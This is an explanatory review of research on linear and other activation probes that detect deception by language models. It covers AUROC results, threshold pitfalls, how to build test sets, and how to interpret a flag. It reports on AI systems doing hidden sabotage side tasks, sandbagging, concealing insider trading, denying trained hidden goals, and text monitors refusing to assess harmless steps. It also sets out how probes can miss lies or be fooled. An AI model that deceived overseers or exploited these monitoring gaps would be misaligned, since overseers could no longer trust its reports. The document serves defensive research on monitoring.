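Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that many later studies use as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training pairs. Each pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe cannot rely on the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict which instruction the model received.

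Although the labels record only the instruction, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a role-playing dataset instead of 96%. The error does not affect the AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold.

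In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Half of them contain a falsehood that the model should be able to recognise, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The earlier answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur. A probe therefore cannot fit the labels by following only the word "Yes" or only the honesty of the earlier answer.

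The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent carries out a task with software tools. In half the episodes, the agent also has instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user did not ask for. After every step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the model on the replies "Yes" and "No". A step's score was the probe's output for "No" minus its output for "Yes", so anything that raised both outputs equally cancelled out.

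More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. The researchers tested four kinds of probe on three large models. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the average AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and model, but by no more than 0.026 for 11 of them. Drawing the same number of transcripts from more of the dataset's 28 sources made little difference once the training set was large.

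The study compared the probes with language models that read the agent's transcript without its private reasoning. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Qwen flagged 30% when it monitored its own transcripts. The probe beat another monitor, Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points across SHADE-Arena and a second environment, BashArena. When Kimi K3 was the agent, however, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the best probe on SHADE-Arena (65.1% against 64.5%).

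Some of the comparisons are unfair to the text monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught nothing at a false-positive rate of 1% on SHADE-Arena, because they refused to assess more than 1% of the harmless steps and the study counted each refusal as an alarm.

The results are good evidence that the probes detect more than the instruction to pursue a side task. That instruction is present from the start of an episode, but the steps before the sabotage count as harmless. On Qwen, those earlier steps make up about a third of the harmless steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have had far too many false positives. However, the agents sabotaged their tasks because researchers had told them to, and an agent acting on a goal of its own might have different activations.

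The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, whereas an operator has to choose them in advance. The operator also has to choose a type of probe, and the best type varied between agents. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a set of linear probes caught 46% of sabotage steps, and a more complex probe that compares activations across tokens caught 29%. On Kimi K3, the linear probes caught 16% and the more complex probe caught 65%. An operator without labelled sabotage from the model being monitored would have found it hard to know which to use.

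Developers already use activation probes in production. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite one such system that defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This use requires only that the probe predict which conversations are harmful.

### One universal probe or several targeted ones?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

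Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The pairs were unlikely to produce probes that detect particular content, because both members of a pair contain the same statement and only the instruction can explain the labels. But the result doesn't show that the probes detect an intention, since they could be detecting a particular kind of instruction. The percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. The instructions covered many kinds of deceit, from white lies to forgery, while the facts were all short statements. The result does confirm that the choice of contrast largely determines what a probe detects.

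Natarajan and colleagues then tested whether one probe could cover ten deception datasets. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this choice used the test labels, and the best of many probes will look good partly by chance.

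Two further experiments suggest that chance does not explain the whole gain. The best of 16 targeted probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. The researchers also generated examples of 16 known types of deception. The probe designed for a type beat the original probe for 12 of the types, but was among the three best targeted probes for only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than the gain of 0.108 suggests.

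Cooney and colleagues trained a general probe on the more varied pairs of Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on 31 models, using prompts that gave many different reasons to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, had a median of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pairs. The more varied pairs improved accuracy on some models and reduced it on others, so variety in the instructions does not by itself produce a universal detector.

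An organisation that knows which types of deception it is worried about can build contrast pairs for them. But it needs a different probe for each type, and it has no probe for types it did not think of.

### Can the training data show which directions will transfer?

A probe may fail on new data because it combines directions that generalise with others that work only on the training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether restricting a probe to a few directions would help. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They chose the directions from the first 100 principal components of the training activations.

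The researchers first used labels from the test domain to find out how well a probe could do. They added one component at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on part of the test data, and measured the result on the rest. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The searches stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the resulting probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the test domain.

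They then tried to find suitable components without these labels. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely the difference was to apply elsewhere. The table shows the AUROCs for the two harder tests. In the first, a model reports on its trading after using inside information.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
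|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The components chosen by the language model closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not improve the results. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the test domain could fail. When Yoo and Skapars refitted a probe on role-playing data using only these components, the refitted probe scored below chance on sandbagging.

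The earlier example of truth and compliance, where the pairs vary only truth, helps explain why the training data may not be enough. If the researcher restricts the probe to multiples of (2, −3), the fit finds the correct readout for truth. If the researcher restricts it to multiples of (1, 0), the probe returns $t + \tfrac32 k$, where *t* is truth and *k* is compliance, so it depends more on compliance than on truth. The two probes are equally accurate on the pairs. A language model that judges the components adds knowledge from outside the dataset, which may be why it can help.

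The study used one model and one training dataset, so it is unclear how often such judgements would be right. An operator would still need test cases from the new domain to find out.

### How many test cases can expose a wrong probe?

Suppose that an operator tests a truth probe on 500 statements, and truth and compliance have different labels on 2% of them. A probe that follows compliance perfectly gets 490 cases right and 10 wrong, so its accuracy as a truth detector is 98%. A probe that follows truth but makes random errors 2% of the time has the same accuracy on average:

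| Probe | 490 cases where truth and compliance agree | 10 cases where they differ | All 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows compliance perfectly | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Follows truth, with 2% random errors | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Only the ten cases in the middle column can show that the compliance probe follows the wrong concept. The overall AUROC obscures the problem just as much. If half of the statements in each group are true, the probe's AUROC is 0.98 on all 500 cases but 0 on those ten.

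Ten cases are also too few to show that a probe is reliable. A probe that gets such cases wrong 26% of the time would pass all ten about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The probe would have to pass 299 such cases without a mistake to show, with the same 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1%. If only 2% of ordinary test cases are of this kind, the operator would need about 15,000 ordinary cases to find 299, so writing them deliberately is more efficient.

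A useful test set therefore contains many examples of all four combinations of truth and compliance, and the operator should report both accuracy and the average score for each combination. The averages can show an influence of compliance that accuracy and AUROC miss. For example, suppose a probe returns $t + 0.9k$, where $t$ is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, and $k$ is 1 for compliant answers and 0 for refusals. It gives a true refusal a score of 1 and a false but compliant answer 0.9, so its AUROC for truth is perfect even though compliance affects the score nearly as much as truth does. A little noise would rank many false but compliant answers above true refusals.

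The same applies to every other property that the operator thinks the probe might track instead of truth, such as how likely a response is. The set also needs a large sample of ordinary conversations to measure false alarms. The sample should include fiction, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe often flagged harmless stories as deceptive. The operator should fix the threshold before looking at the test results.

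### Where do labelled lies come from?

Real lies by the model an operator wants to monitor are the hardest examples to obtain, since nobody may have caught it lying yet. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that evaluating a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that researchers currently lack such examples. They consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

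One workaround is to train a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so they also have to show what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include only lies they can detect in some other way, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One group of models assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers also asked these models for translations into French, whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across many such indirect tests, the two base models relied on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases.

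The original probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models (0.5 is chance). Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated them. Accuracy was also at chance when a prompt told an untrained model to hide the user's gender, so training was not the only cause.

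Hollinsworth and colleagues applied one of their own probes to seven of the same models and measured a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to other questions. The best probe of Cooney and colleagues had a median of 0.75, though on a slightly different set of models and questions. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the particular probes used.

Another way to get labels is to ask for the model's view before giving it a reason to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a supposed answer key with a different answer, and kept the responses that followed the key without mentioning it. For comparison, they used responses to a key that agreed with the model's original answer. Finally, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key.

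In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes separated the two groups almost perfectly. The model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" did too, so a probe was not needed to get this information. Here the researchers also tested thresholds chosen to flag 5% of honest examples in separate data. With these thresholds, the study's transformer-based probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged 0% to 7% of the honest responses in all but the two models with the fewest active parameters. In those two models, the same probe and one other flagged 20% to 97% of the honest responses.

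This test distinguishes the model's beliefs from the answers in the key, but it may not distinguish those beliefs from the facts. A model that gives the same answer ten times is probably right in most cases, so a probe that detects wrong answers could also do well on the test. To tell belief from fact, the researchers would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

Labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked an existing dataset in which models supposedly gave wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. For 34% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that were labelled as lies, an automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct. The check also makes errors, but with labels this uncertain, a probe's low score may be due more to the dataset than to the probe.

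### What can an operator conclude from a reading?

A flag makes a lie more likely, but how much more depends on how common lies are. Let *r* be the share of lies that a probe flags and *f* the share of honest responses that it flags. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of a lie after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

$$\text{odds of a lie after no flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

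The table applies this to three results from Hollinsworth and colleagues. The last two concern models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. One answers maths questions wrongly in English, and the other recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers.

| Test | Deceptive cases flagged | Honest cases flagged | Odds after a flag | Odds after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 1% | × 73 | × 0.27 |
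| Denials of answering maths questions wrongly | 5% | 2% | × 2.5 | × 0.97 |
| Denials of promoting Bird Labs | 94% | 2% | × 47 | × 0.06 |

If one step in a thousand is sabotage, a flag in the first test raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 7%. That is a good reason to read the transcript, but not to assume the agent is misbehaving. An operator also can't multiply the odds again for each new flag in an episode, because consecutive steps share most of their text, so the probe's errors on them are unlikely to be independent.

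A high reading means that an activation resembles those from the deceptive training examples more than those from the honest ones, but we can't tell from the reading why it does. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be another case of a probe tracking the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

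On the same dataset, in which models are under pressure to deny known facts, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is below chance. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.626 but would lower the AUROC on another dataset from 0.984 to 0.016. The low score is evidence that the probe tracks something that accompanies honesty in one dataset and deception in the other, not that the model has stopped representing the truth. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

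A low reading is informative only if the probe is known to catch the kind of lie in question. In the maths example, the absence of a flag hardly changes the odds. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe, at the moment of the denial, that it has the hidden goal. Their evidence is that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. But their probes had mostly learned from falsehoods that contradict earlier text, and the added example makes the denial one of these. The probe may therefore have missed a real lie in the original test.

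A reassuring probe result may apply only to the prompts tested. The Bird Labs model pursues its goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. When the prompt described a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, which may well have been honest, since the model then behaved as if it had no such goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would get low readings from a model that promotes Bird Labs to every business customer who asks about renting computer chips.
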